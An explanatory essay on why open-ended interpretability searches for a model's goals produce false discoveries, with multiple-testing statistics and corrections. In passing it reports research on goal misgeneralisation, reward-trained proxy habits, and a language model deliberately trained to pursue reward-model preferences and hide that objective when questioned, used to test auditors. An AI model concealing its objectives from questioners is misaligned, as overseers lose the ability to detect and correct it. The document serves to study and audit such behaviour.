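# False discoveries in open-ended searches for a model's goals

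## Looking inside a network for a goal nobody has named

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its inner workings. Developers choose the rewards and examples that a network trains on, but they do not directly choose the goals it ends up pursuing, which may differ from what they intended. Researchers who suspect such a difference may scan thousands of internal components, or run the network through hundreds of test situations, and pick out whatever looks like a goal. Such a search can produce a false discovery, a reported finding that is untrue, such as a claim that some component is the network's goal when it isn't.

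### The mouse that went to the corner

Much of the vocabulary comes from simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. In one game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a newly generated maze. The researchers always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, then placed it at random afterwards. The mouse still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

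The corner is a *proxy goal*, something a system learned to pursue because it went along with the intended goal during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as one for which the best behaviour is much the same as for the true goal in most training situations, but radically different in some new ones. The paper calls a maze "distinguishing" if a mouse can do as well as possible by the proxy goal and still do badly by the true one. Suppose a share α of the training mazes is distinguishing, scores run from 0 to 1, and training can end at any average score within ε of the best possible. A mouse that heads for the corner in every maze loses at most 1 point in each distinguishing maze and nothing elsewhere, so it loses at most α on average. If α ≤ ε, training can produce that mouse. When the cheese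 is always in the corner, α is zero, so this condition holds for any ε.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent in a new situation keeps its capabilities but uses them towards the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, contrast this with an ordinary loss of capability. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered around the obstacles and followed the bot, collecting repeated penalties.

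Langosco and colleagues turn the same contrast into a comparison of probabilities. For a recorded path τ, they compute its probability if it came from an agent optimising some reward, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$, and its probability if it came from a "device", a fixed policy that optimises nothing, $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$. They count low reward together with $p_{\rm agt} > p_{\rm dev}$ as goal misgeneralisation. The method worked well in a small grid world, where a policy that went to where the goal used to be got a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent, and a policy that had broken got 0.0674. But the method needs a list of possible rewards with a prior probability for each, and the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments, so it offers little help with a language model.

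A network may also have more than one goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested one of these maze agents, trained with the cheese anywhere in the upper right five-by-five region, on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It went for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. Using three distances in the maze, they could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

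### What researchers can read and change

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer computes a set of numbers, called *activations*, that depend on the input. Mini and colleagues count 32,768 activations at a single point about halfway through their maze network, arranged in 128 grids called channels, and language models are far larger. The activations at one layer define a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A *direction* is a line in that space. A researcher can measure how far along the line each input falls, or push the activations along it. One common way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from the activations, such as whether the cheese is on the left.

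Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things at once, which makes them poor candidates for a meaning. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get round this. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a plain account of it: a second network learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In one standard version, training minimises

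$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $\hat{x}$ for the SAE's reconstruction of them, and $z$ for the list of how strongly each dictionary item is present. The λ term penalises large entries in $z$ and so drives most of them to zero. Each item in the dictionary is a *feature*. Early SAEs, trained on a tiny one-layer model, yielded features with descriptions such as "Arabic text". The description is not part of the feature, though. Somebody has to supply it, and because there are too many features to read by hand the somebody is often another language model, which compares texts where the feature is strongly active with texts where it is weak and proposes what the strong ones have in common.

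A researcher can read activations to learn what information is there, but has to change them to learn whether that information affects behaviour. *Ablation* means removing or replacing a component's activation to see whether behaviour changes. The crudest form sets the activation to zero, while *resampling* replaces it with its value on another input. *Steering* means adding to or raising an activation to push behaviour in a chosen way. Peng and colleagues mention the best-known case, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and manipulated it to make a chatbot that worked the bridge into its responses.

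### Searching with and without a name

CoinRun, another game that Langosco and colleagues used, provides an example of a test for a named goal. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When coins were later placed elsewhere, the trained agent generally ignored them and ran to the end. It might have learned to move right, or to move to the wall. Langosco and colleagues named both possibilities, then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

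An *open-ended search* names no goal in advance. The researcher examines a large set of *candidates*, which are individual items such as features, directions, channels or test environments, and reports those that look goal-like. Peng and colleagues draw the same distinction between named and unnamed targets for SAEs in general. The question "Does this text mention dogs?" specifies a concept, while "what concepts predict engagement with news headlines?" requires the method to find one. They concede that SAEs lose to simpler methods when the concept is known beforehand, but argue that SAEs are valuable for discovering concepts that nobody specified. The discovered concept may be familiar. In their example, a researcher knows what surprise is but did not know that it predicts clicks.

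In the CoinRun test, researchers named the possible goals first, so the agent's behaviour could contradict them. An open-ended search is more prone to error because someone chooses the name afterwards to fit whatever the search returned.

The reason to search openly is that the proxy that matters may be one nobody has thought of. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues knew what to look for because they had put the proxy there, but outside such experiments nobody plants it. Their own results include a small example. In a game where the agent earns reward by opening chests with keys, they trained it with chests plentiful and tested it with keys plentiful. It hoarded keys, as they expected. Occasionally it also spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the top right corner of the screen, which probably nobody would have listed in advance as a possible goal.

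OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them. The habit later appeared without that personality too. Nobody has shown that this verbal tic is a goal, but it entered the models the way a proxy goal would. Employees and users noticed it before anyone had a theory of it.

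Knowing a model's training history makes its goal easier to guess, but the guess can still be wrong. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to seek coloured shapes, many of them in two stages with different targets, and then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 test environments. Among the agents trained without distracting objects, preferences were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape affected the agents' choices more than colour did, and values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for properties that the second target lacked. A researcher who looked only at the last training objective would have guessed wrong. Brown and Young also built a model with few parameters that predicts the agents'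 preferences from their training history. The learned goal can therefore be guessed in a toy setting with a short, known history, but large language models offer neither condition.

Arguably, one can skip the search by training the model so that it doesn't learn an unintended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume no prior knowledge of the proxy goal and train the agent against an adversary that keeps picking the mazes where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. They prove that, in the ideal case, this rules out goal misgeneralisation. In their experiments it reduced misgeneralisation but did not eliminate it. However, the method needs a reward that stays reliable in the unusual situations where the proxy and intended goals favour different actions, and it can't help someone who has been handed a finished model.

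Researchers practise searching finished models by planting goals in them. In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly (a reward model is the automatic grader used in training chatbots), and to hide this objective when questioned. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. The three with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, but the team that could only send it messages did not. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, have since built 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, and had them examined by an investigator agent, a language model with tools and instructions to find out what is wrong with another model. In both studies the findings could be checked against what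 the researchers had planted. An ordinary model has no known answer to check against, so a finding has to be judged by what exactly the searcher is claiming.

### What a goal claim asserts

A search may conclude that a particular feature is the model's goal, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the field lacks an established method for attributing goals to agents. One difficulty is that "goal" is sometimes defined purely by behaviour. For Shah and colleagues, behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well. They note that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour, and that the model need not represent any of them internally. Marks and colleagues say a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide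 variety of settings, including ones it never met in training. Their definition also places no requirements on the model's internals.

Calling a feature a goal goes further than either definition. It implies that the feature is present and carries the information in its label, and that changing the feature changes the network's behaviour. It also implies that the feature works as an aim across situations, so that when circumstances change, the network changes its actions to reach the same end.

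Presence is the easiest of these to show. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, walk through text versions of grid mazes to an assigned square. Probes recovered from its activations a coarse map of its own position and the target's. The target's location was in the prompt, so finding it in the activations was expected. An aim is much harder to establish. Some of the mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. The model was drawn to the key in this kind of maze, but it would take tests in many other kinds to tell whether "get the key" should be called a goal.

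### Four ways the claim can be false

The four cases that follow are invented.

An association between a feature and a behavior may be due to chance. Suppose a researcher watches one feature while a mouse runs 20 mazes, and notes for each maze whether the feature was strongly active and whether the mouse went to the corner, which it does about half the time. In 15 of the mazes, either the feature is active and the mouse goes to the corner, or the feature is inactive and the mouse goes elsewhere, so the researcher reports a corner feature. Over the next 200 mazes, the two match in only about 100, as expected if they were unrelated.

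To measure how surprising 15 out of 20 is, statisticians begin with a *null hypothesis*, a precise statement that there is nothing to find. Here it states that the feature and the mouse's destination are unrelated, so that each agreement is a coin toss. The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as striking as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Twenty tosses can fall in 1,048,576 ways, of which 21,700 have 15 heads or more, so p ≈ 0.021. Many fields would call this result statistically significant because p is below 0.05. Since the calculation assumes that the feature is unrelated to the corner, 0.021 cannot be the probability that it is unrelated, though people often read it that way. Even when a feature is chosen before anyone sees the data and tested only once, the 0.05 threshold lets through about one unrelated feature in twenty.

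A network may contain information that does not affect its behavior. Suppose a shop's chatbot has a feature that is active when a customer hints at a large budget, and a researcher concludes that the bot aims to sell expensive goods. When the feature is set to zero, however, the bot recommends the same products as before. The network could have learned the feature simply because a customer's budget helps predict what the customer will write next. A low p-value does not rule out this error, because the correlation between the feature and the budget is real, and with enough conversations p can become arbitrarily small.

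The network may use the feature for something other than representing a goal. Suppose a feature represents "wall ahead" and is active just before the mouse turns towards the upper right. When a researcher ablates it, the mouse bumps into walls and reaches neither the corner nor the cheese. The mouse needs this feature whatever its destination, so its failure to reach the corner doesn't show that the feature represents the corner as a goal.

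Finally, the finding may be real but have the wrong name, or several names may fit it equally well. For example, a researcher might find a feature that drives a coding assistant's choice between a short answer and a careful one in every programming language tested, and call it "be thorough". If the more thorough answer was also the longer one in every test, "write more" fits the results just as well. Only a task where the careful answer is brief can separate the two. CoinRun posed the same problem until a test with a permeable wall separated "move right" from "move to the wall". Even then, the answer differed between two parts of the agent. The part that chooses actions kept moving it right, while the part that estimates future reward gave its highest values at the wall.

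These four correspond, though not one to one, to the four failure modes in explanations of neural networks that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain activity using a standard analysis. Estimation error covers variation between datasets or training runs and missing statistical corrections, so it includes the chance association. Estimand/claim mismatch means that the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about. The paper's example is a concept that a probe can read off the activations, reported as evidence that the network computes it, which is similar to the case of the chatbot and its customers' budgets. "Wall ahead" is also a mismatch, since the ablation measured dependence and the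 claim was about an aim. Non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, is the case of "be thorough" and "write more". Misspecification, where even the best explanation under consideration fits badly, has no separate counterpart among the four. The nearest thing to it is a search that has to label some feature as the goal of a network that has no single goal, or none that any one feature carries.

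*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems. Standard statistics can deal with estimation error, and a sharper null hypothesis (for instance, that the same method would find as much in a network with random weights) deals with much of the mismatch, but more data of the same kind will never decide between two accounts that predict the same data. The paper also exempts exploratory work from its framework, because exploration is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. That exemption covers an open-ended search as long as its output is a list of things to check, but it doesn't cover the claim "This feature is the model's goal."

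## How searching many candidates produces false findings

In the invented maze example, the researcher watched a single feature, which had a 2.1% chance of matching the mouse's destination in 15 or more of 20 mazes by luck. Suppose the researcher instead checks 32,768 features, none of which is related to where the mouse goes. Each has the same 2.1% chance, so about 678 of them will match in 15 or more mazes, and about seven will match in 18 or more. The best one will probably match in 18 or 19, which would persuade most people who saw that result on its own.

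Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Enkhbayar warns that someone who searches roughly this many features for ones related to sentiment might find hundreds, most of which may be false.

### Counting the errors

A *family* is the full set of tests over which a researcher counts errors. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false discovery in the family. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false, with the share counted as zero when a search reports nothing. The significance threshold, by contrast, limits the chance of error in one test and does not adjust for how many others the researcher ran.

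If all $m$ candidates in a family are unrelated to the behaviour, the tests are independent and the threshold is α, then each test avoids a false hit with probability 1 − α. (A *hit* is a candidate that passes the threshold.) The family-wise error rate is therefore

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

If there are no real effects and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at α = 0.05 is 34% for eight tests and 64% for twenty (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009, *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*), and 99.4% for a hundred (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020, *Dealing with multiple testing*). Mini and colleagues counted 128 channels in their maze network. If none of them had anything to do with the corner, a researcher who tested them all at 0.05 should expect 128 × 0.05 = 6.4 false hits, and would have a 99.9% chance of at least one. For 32,768 features, the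 expected number is about 1,640.

The example so far has assumed that no feature represents a goal. Now suppose that 10 of the 32,768 features do, and that the researcher uses the stricter threshold of 0.001. Suppose also that the test has 80% *power*, meaning that a real goal feature has an 80% chance of passing. The researcher can expect 8 true hits, plus about 33 false ones from the other 32,758 features. About four out of five hits would be false, even though every hit has p < 0.001.

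More generally, if $m_1$ of the $m$ candidates are real and the power is $w$, the false share of the hits is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha(m-m_1)}{\alpha(m-m_1)+w\,m_1}$$

The table keeps the threshold at 0.001 and the power at 80%, and changes only how many real goal features there are to find.

| Real goal features among 32,768 | Expected true hits | Expected false hits | False share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
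| 1 | 0.8 | 33 | 98% |
| 10 | 8 | 33 | 80% |
| 100 | 80 | 33 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 32 | 4% |

The false share, which is roughly the FDR, depends heavily on how rare the real features are. The family-wise error rate is practically 100% in every row, because with about 33 false hits expected, at least one is almost certain. The bottom row is good enough for a researcher who wants a list of leads, but no row is good enough for someone who needs every item on the list to be right. When there is nothing real to find, every hit is false, so the FDR equals the family-wise error rate.

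A researcher running an open-ended search doesn't know which row applies. The number of hits gives some indication, since 833 hits are hard to explain if chance produces 33, but 35 hits could easily include two real features or none.

### The salmon in the scanner

Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks a signal related to blood flow in thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. Analysts often test each voxel separately to see whether it responds to what the person in the scanner is doing.

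In 2005, Craig Bennett scanned a dead salmon while he and his colleagues at Dartmouth College were developing scanning protocols, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. Three years later, while preparing a presentation on false positives, he ran the fish's data through the usual statistics.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it 15 photographs of people and asking it to work out what emotion each person was feeling. Each photograph appeared for 10 seconds, followed by 12 seconds of rest. The researchers compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal at rest. At p < 0.001, 16 of the 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. When the researchers controlled the false discovery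 rate or the family-wise error rate, no voxels remained significant, even at a permissive level of 0.25.

Chance alone predicts about 8 significant voxels out of 8,064 at that threshold, so 16 is moderately more than expected. Two features of the poster's methods may explain the excess. The researchers smoothed the images over 8 millimetres, which makes neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so false hits come in clumps. They also did not correct for correlation between successive readings of the same voxel, which can make p-values too small. A real search has similar problems, so multiplying the number of candidates by the threshold only roughly estimates how many false hits it will produce.

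Bennett and colleagues were arguing against the common practice of using a threshold of 0.001 and ignoring very small clusters, which many researchers believed was strict enough to solve the problem. In a separate article, Bennett et al. (2009) surveyed six major neuroimaging journals and found that 25% to 30% of the fMRI articles each published in 2008 used uncorrected thresholds.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for an untrained copy of BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and found the directions along which its activations varied most in each layer. Some of these directions correlated (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive or negative. The paper describes the correlations as individually weak and unlikely to survive a correction for the number of tests. False hits are harder to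 recognise in a trained network, which contains real structure as well as noise.

### Why the best candidate gets worse on retest

A measured effect is the true effect plus noise. When a researcher picks the largest of many measurements, noise has probably pushed it upwards. A retest has new noise, so the measured effect will probably shrink. That is why the invented corner feature dropped to chance level over 200 further mazes.

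Real effects also tend to look smaller on a retest. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution and the researcher looks for effects in one direction with a p-value threshold of 0.001. A real effect with an 80% chance of passing will look about 9% too large, on average, when it passes. A weak one with only a 10% chance will look about twice as large as it is, because it can pass only when noise inflates the measurement substantially. A retest of such a weak effect should therefore find about half the original effect, on average, and the retest must be larger than the original test to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

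Gelman and colleagues use the term "Type M" (magnitude) error for getting the size of an effect badly wrong, such as calling it large when it is close to zero. They point out that noisier measurements produce larger estimates, so looking at subgroups instead of a main effect makes it more likely that something will look impressive. Many SAE features are rarely active. If one was active in only 6 of 2,000 conversations, the estimate of its effect rests on those 6 and is very noisy. Ranking features by estimated effect will tend to put such features near the top.

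Gelman and colleagues would adjust the estimates rather than the threshold. They fit a multilevel model, which treats all the effects as coming from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average, with the noisiest estimates moving furthest. In a dictionary where most features do nothing, this would pull the estimates for features that seem to have an effect by chance back towards zero. But a model that assumes a single bell-shaped spread of effects may also shrink the estimate for the one feature that really is exceptional. Ecologists have also examined the approach, and *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (2019) concludes that such models are not immune to the multiple comparisons problem.

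Pawitan and Sjölander describe how the same selection can occur without anyone running a large search. Suppose 100 research groups each test a different gene that has no effect. About five will get a significant result by luck, and those five are much more likely to publish and then fail to replicate, which is called the "winner's curse". No group can correct for this in its own statistics, because each ran only one test. Interpretability teams would be in the same position if each examined one model and published only when it found something goal-like.

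### What belongs in the family

The figure of 32,768 covers one layer and one dictionary. A researcher who tries 6 layers, 3 dictionaries per layer, 4 sets of prompts and 5 random seeds runs 360 times as many tests, or almost 11.8 million. At a threshold of 0.001, about 11,800 unrelated combinations would pass.

The repeats can raise or lower the chance of a false finding, depending on how the researcher uses them. Suppose the five seeds produce five separate runs of the same test. If a feature counts as a hit when it passes any of them, an unrelated feature's chance of passing rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. If it has to pass all five, the chance drops to one in a million billion, provided the runs share no noise. Runs that use the same prompts do share noise, so a chance pattern in those prompts can appear in all five. If researchers train a new SAE with each seed, a feature in one dictionary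 may also have no clear counterpart in another.

It is also unclear which tests belong to the same family. Pawitan and Sjölander illustrate this with a trial of a cancer drug that compared patients on 10 characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, was for the Karnofsky index, a measure of how well a patient can function. Multiplied by 10 to correct for the number of tests, it becomes 0.07, which is not significant. The researchers would not have needed this correction if they had declared the index their main interest beforehand. A second group that studied only that index could also have asked for the data and reported 0.007 uncorrected, so the same data would give a significant result for one group and not for the other.

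The two researchers in the maze example are in a similar position. One suspected the corner and tested a particular channel, perhaps because an earlier paper had pointed to it. The other scanned 128 channels and found the same one. Both have the same p-value. Pawitan and Sjölander trace the puzzle to scientists using p-values for two purposes. A p-value measures how badly one dataset fits a hypothesis, for which the other tests are irrelevant. It also measures how often a procedure would give a false positive if repeated, and scanning 128 channels does so much more often than checking one. The second researcher needs the second use, because the channel was found by scanning.

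No single rule defines the family of tests for every purpose. Pawitan and Sjölander note that even in genetics, which adopted a very strict threshold, researchers usually correct for the number of genetic variants but not for the number of traits they study. A reader can at least ask how many candidates had a chance to become the reported finding. This number includes candidates that the researcher looked at and dropped without recording them, which are often the hardest to count.

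### Searching environments

Some open-ended searches go through test environments instead of features. In these searches, the claim that there is an environment where the agent picks up useless keys needs different evidence from the similar-sounding claim that the agent tends to pick up useless keys. The second claim is about how often the agent does this across some range of environments.

Suppose an agent picks up a useless key in 10% of its runs, whatever the environment, and a researcher runs it 20 times in each of 276 environments, the number Brown and Young used. In a typical environment it picks up the key twice. In the worst one it will probably pick up the key six or seven times, so the researcher might wrongly report that this environment triples the rate.

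Running the agent another 200 times in that environment would settle the existence claim. If it takes the key about 20 times, the earlier result was luck. If it takes the key about 70 times, something in the environment brings out the behaviour, and it no longer matters how many environments the researcher searched to find it. When both the agent and the environment are deterministic, no repeat is needed, because every run will end the same way.

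None of this supports the claim about frequency. Suppose the rate really is 35% in the worst environment and 10% in the other 275. The average across all of them is 10.1%. A researcher who treats the rate in the worst environment as typical overstates the agent's average interest in keys more than threefold, and repeating the run in that environment will reproduce the error. To estimate a tendency, the researcher has to state which environments the claim covers and sample from them without regard to the results.

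Existence claims can matter more than claims about averages. If an agent reliably deletes backups in one environment out of 276, its developer will want to know, even if the average across environments is reassuring. But this result doesn't support a claim about the agent's goal, because one extreme environment can't show the consistency across settings that Marks and colleagues require of an objective.

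### Are most hits of an open search false?

The arithmetic suggests a general argument against the findings of open-ended searches:

1. An open-ended search examines a very large number of candidates.
2. Few of them, and possibly none, are goals.
3. The researcher chooses hits by a threshold that ignores how many candidates there were.
4. So most of the hits are false.

The conclusion holds for 32,768 features, 10 of them real, and a threshold of 0.001, and having fewer real features would strengthen it. But each premise can be false, and the argument also depends on an assumption not on the list.

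The features in a dictionary may be correlated, in which case there are fewer separate tests than features. As an extreme case, suppose the 32,768 features fall into 1,024 groups of 32 and all the features in a group behave identically. The expected number of false hits at a threshold of 0.001 is still 33, because correlation doesn't change an average. But the chance of getting any false hits falls from practically 100% to 64%, and any false hits come in groups of 32. This makes false findings more convincing, because a researcher who finds 32 features all pointing to the corner is likely to treat them as 32 pieces of evidence instead of one.

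Whether few candidates are real depends on what counts as real. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features in the Pythia dictionary for a relation to sentiment and selected 129, aiming for a false discovery rate of 10%. If that result is right, real associations are common, at least among very active features and for something as pervasive as sentiment. Gelman and colleagues doubt that an effect is ever exactly zero. If that holds for networks, almost every feature has some relation to almost every behaviour, and hardly any hit is false in the strict sense of having no relation at all.

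That doesn't make a claim about goals any safer. A tiny real effect on where the mouse goes doesn't make a feature the mouse's goal, and a feature for "wall ahead" may have a large effect without being a goal either. If only goals count as real findings, real findings are still rare, and 33 is the minimum number of false hits, because features that are related to the behaviour without being goals will also pass the threshold. Gelman and colleagues accept that FDR methods may suit fields like genetics, where researchers expect some real effects among a vast number of zeros. An open-ended search for a goal looks more like genetics than like their example, an educational programme for premature babies at eight sites.

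The argument also depends on real effects being modest compared with the noise, which is why the 10 real features had only an 80% chance of passing. Over 20 mazes, the best of 32,768 unrelated features matches the mouse's destination about 90% of the time. Over 200 mazes, the best would match only about 129 times, or 65%. A feature that truly tracked the destination in 90% of mazes would match about 180 times, so a researcher could require 150 matches without rejecting it. If the real effect is large and there is plenty of data, the search can produce almost no chance findings.

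Collecting data is much easier with a neural network than with patients or salmon, because a researcher can run the network on thousands more inputs. I think this difference is the weakest point in the argument. But extra inputs reduce only the noise that comes from having few inputs. If the claim is about what a training method tends to produce, the sample size is the number of trained networks, and few people can afford to train many. Extra inputs also make trivially small associations significant. If a researcher keeps the threshold at 0.001 as the data grows, a smaller share of the hits will be due to chance, but many more will be real associations that aren't goals.

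Researchers often don't correct their thresholds for the number of candidates they search, although statistical methods exist for doing so. Enkhbayar notes that they often instead choose features that "look interpretable" or apply arbitrary cut-offs to how strongly features are active. Another common approach is to rank the features and read the top 20, with no threshold. Ranking has the same defect as an uncorrected threshold, because there will always be a top 20, even in a network with random weights.

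### Whether exploration should tolerate false leads

Someone can accept that most hits are false and still see no need to correct for the number of tests. Rothman (1990), the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, argued against any such correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. He pointed out that the chance of wrongly rejecting any one true null hypothesis at the 0.05 level is 5%, whether a researcher tests one or a billion. The total number of errors rises only because the number of tests does. Correction reduces these errors but makes researchers miss more real associations, and he thought that scientists should not be so afraid of wrong leads that they overlook important ones.

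Rothman also attacked the theory he saw behind correction, a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever one observes. He thought this contradicted the basic premise of empirical research, that nature follows regular laws. Frane answers that the standard corrections don't need this assumption, because they limit the family-wise error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. Frane seems right about the mathematics, but Rothman's point about missed findings still stands.

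Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, say that exploratory research should be "mild", meaning that it allows some false positives among the candidates it selects. It should also let the researcher choose candidates after seeing the data, for example by following up those ranked second, third and fourth because they share a theme. Goeman and Solari accept some false positives because later validation experiments will detect and remove them. They still want the researcher to know roughly how many to expect, since validation takes work. An open-ended search is justified in tolerating false positives in this way only if somebody does the validation.

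How many false findings to tolerate depends on how many leads there are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Pawitan and Sjölander contrast fields with few leads, where researchers seldom correct for multiple testing, with genetics, where there are far too many leads. From about the 1980s to the early 2000s, geneticists tested one suspected gene at a time, and few of their findings replicated. When technology allowed them to test millions of variants at once, they had already spent years chasing false effects, and they adopted a significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ knowing that they would miss real ones.

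Like the geneticists, a team searching for a model's goal has more leads than it can check, but a miss may do much more harm, because the missed goal could be the dangerous one. This is a reason to keep the threshold loose, up to a point. In the example with 10 real features, a threshold of 0.001 gives about 41 leads, 8 of them real, and a team could follow up all 41. Loosening the threshold to 0.05 would probably recover both missing features, but it would also add about 1,600 false leads, more than most teams could check carefully.

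## Statistical corrections and what they guarantee

Testing 32,768 features at p < 0.001 produces about 33 false hits when no real effects exist. A researcher can reduce that number by making the threshold depend on how many candidates the search examined. Methods for doing this differ in the kind of error they limit and in what they assume about dependence between the tests.

### Limiting the chance of any false finding

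The *Bonferroni correction* divides the error rate that the researcher will tolerate, α, by the number of candidates, $m$. A candidate with p-value $p_i$ counts as a finding if

$$p_i \le \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

With m = 32,768 features and α = 0.05, the threshold α/m is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose $m_0$ of the features are unrelated to the behaviour. Each passes with probability at most α/m, so the expected number of false findings is at most $m_0\alpha/m \le \alpha$. The chance of at least one false finding, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed this expected number. This holds however the tests are related, even if many features are near-copies of each other.

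The correction also makes the search miss more real features. In the earlier example, 10 features were real and each had an 80% chance of passing at 0.001. If the noise is normal and the test is one-sided, each has only about a 23% chance of passing at 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the researcher should expect to find about two of them. Large effects still pass easily. For example, a feature that matches the mouse's destination in 36 of 40 mazes has a p-value of about 9 × 10⁻⁸.

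*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee, also under any dependence, and never finds less than Bonferroni:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(m)}$.
2. Starting with the smallest, compare each $p_{(k)}$ with $\alpha/(m-k+1)$.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and report the candidates before it.

The thresholds can loosen without weakening the guarantee. When the method reaches the first unrelated candidate in the sorted list, none of the $m_0$ unrelated candidates has been tested yet, so the threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. A false finding therefore occurs only if the smallest of their p-values falls below $\alpha/m_0$, and by Bonferroni's argument the chance of that is at most α. The improvement is tiny in a large search, where ten findings among 32,768 features loosen the threshold by 0.03%.

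Both methods assume the p-values are accurate, and at such strict thresholds the p-values must be accurate far into the tail of the distribution. The usual formulas may be inaccurate there for a feature active in only 6 of 2,000 conversations. A researcher can instead shuffle the outcomes at random many times and count how often a shuffled dataset gives at least as strong an association as the real one. But 1,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 1/1,001, and getting down to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ takes at least 655,359 shuffles.

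### Limiting the false share of the findings

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (1995) controls the false discovery rate at a chosen level $q$:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$.
3. Report the $k$ candidates with the smallest p-values.

At a threshold $t$, unrelated candidates produce at most about $mt$ false hits. If $k$ candidates pass, the share that are false is roughly $mt/k$, and keeping that share at or below $q$ requires $t \le kq/m$. The threshold therefore loosens as more candidates pass. In the example with 10 real features, the procedure at $q = 0.1$ would find roughly four of them, twice as many as Bonferroni.

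The proof requires the tests to be independent, or to have a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a small p-value for an unrelated candidate never makes larger p-values more likely for the others. In *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) argues that tests on dictionary features plausibly depend on one another in complicated ways, which rules out methods with such conditions. For instance, one type of SAE keeps only a fixed number of features active at a time, so when one feature becomes active, another may drop out.

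The *Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* works under any dependence. It follows the same steps but replaces $q$ with

$$\frac{q}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m}$$

For 32,768 features the sum is about 11, so every threshold becomes eleven times stricter.

The table shows the results of applying these procedures to ten invented p-values, with α and $q$ both set to 0.05. Without correction, seven of the ten would count as significant. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.005 for every p-value and gives two findings.

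| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0031 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0053 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0230 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
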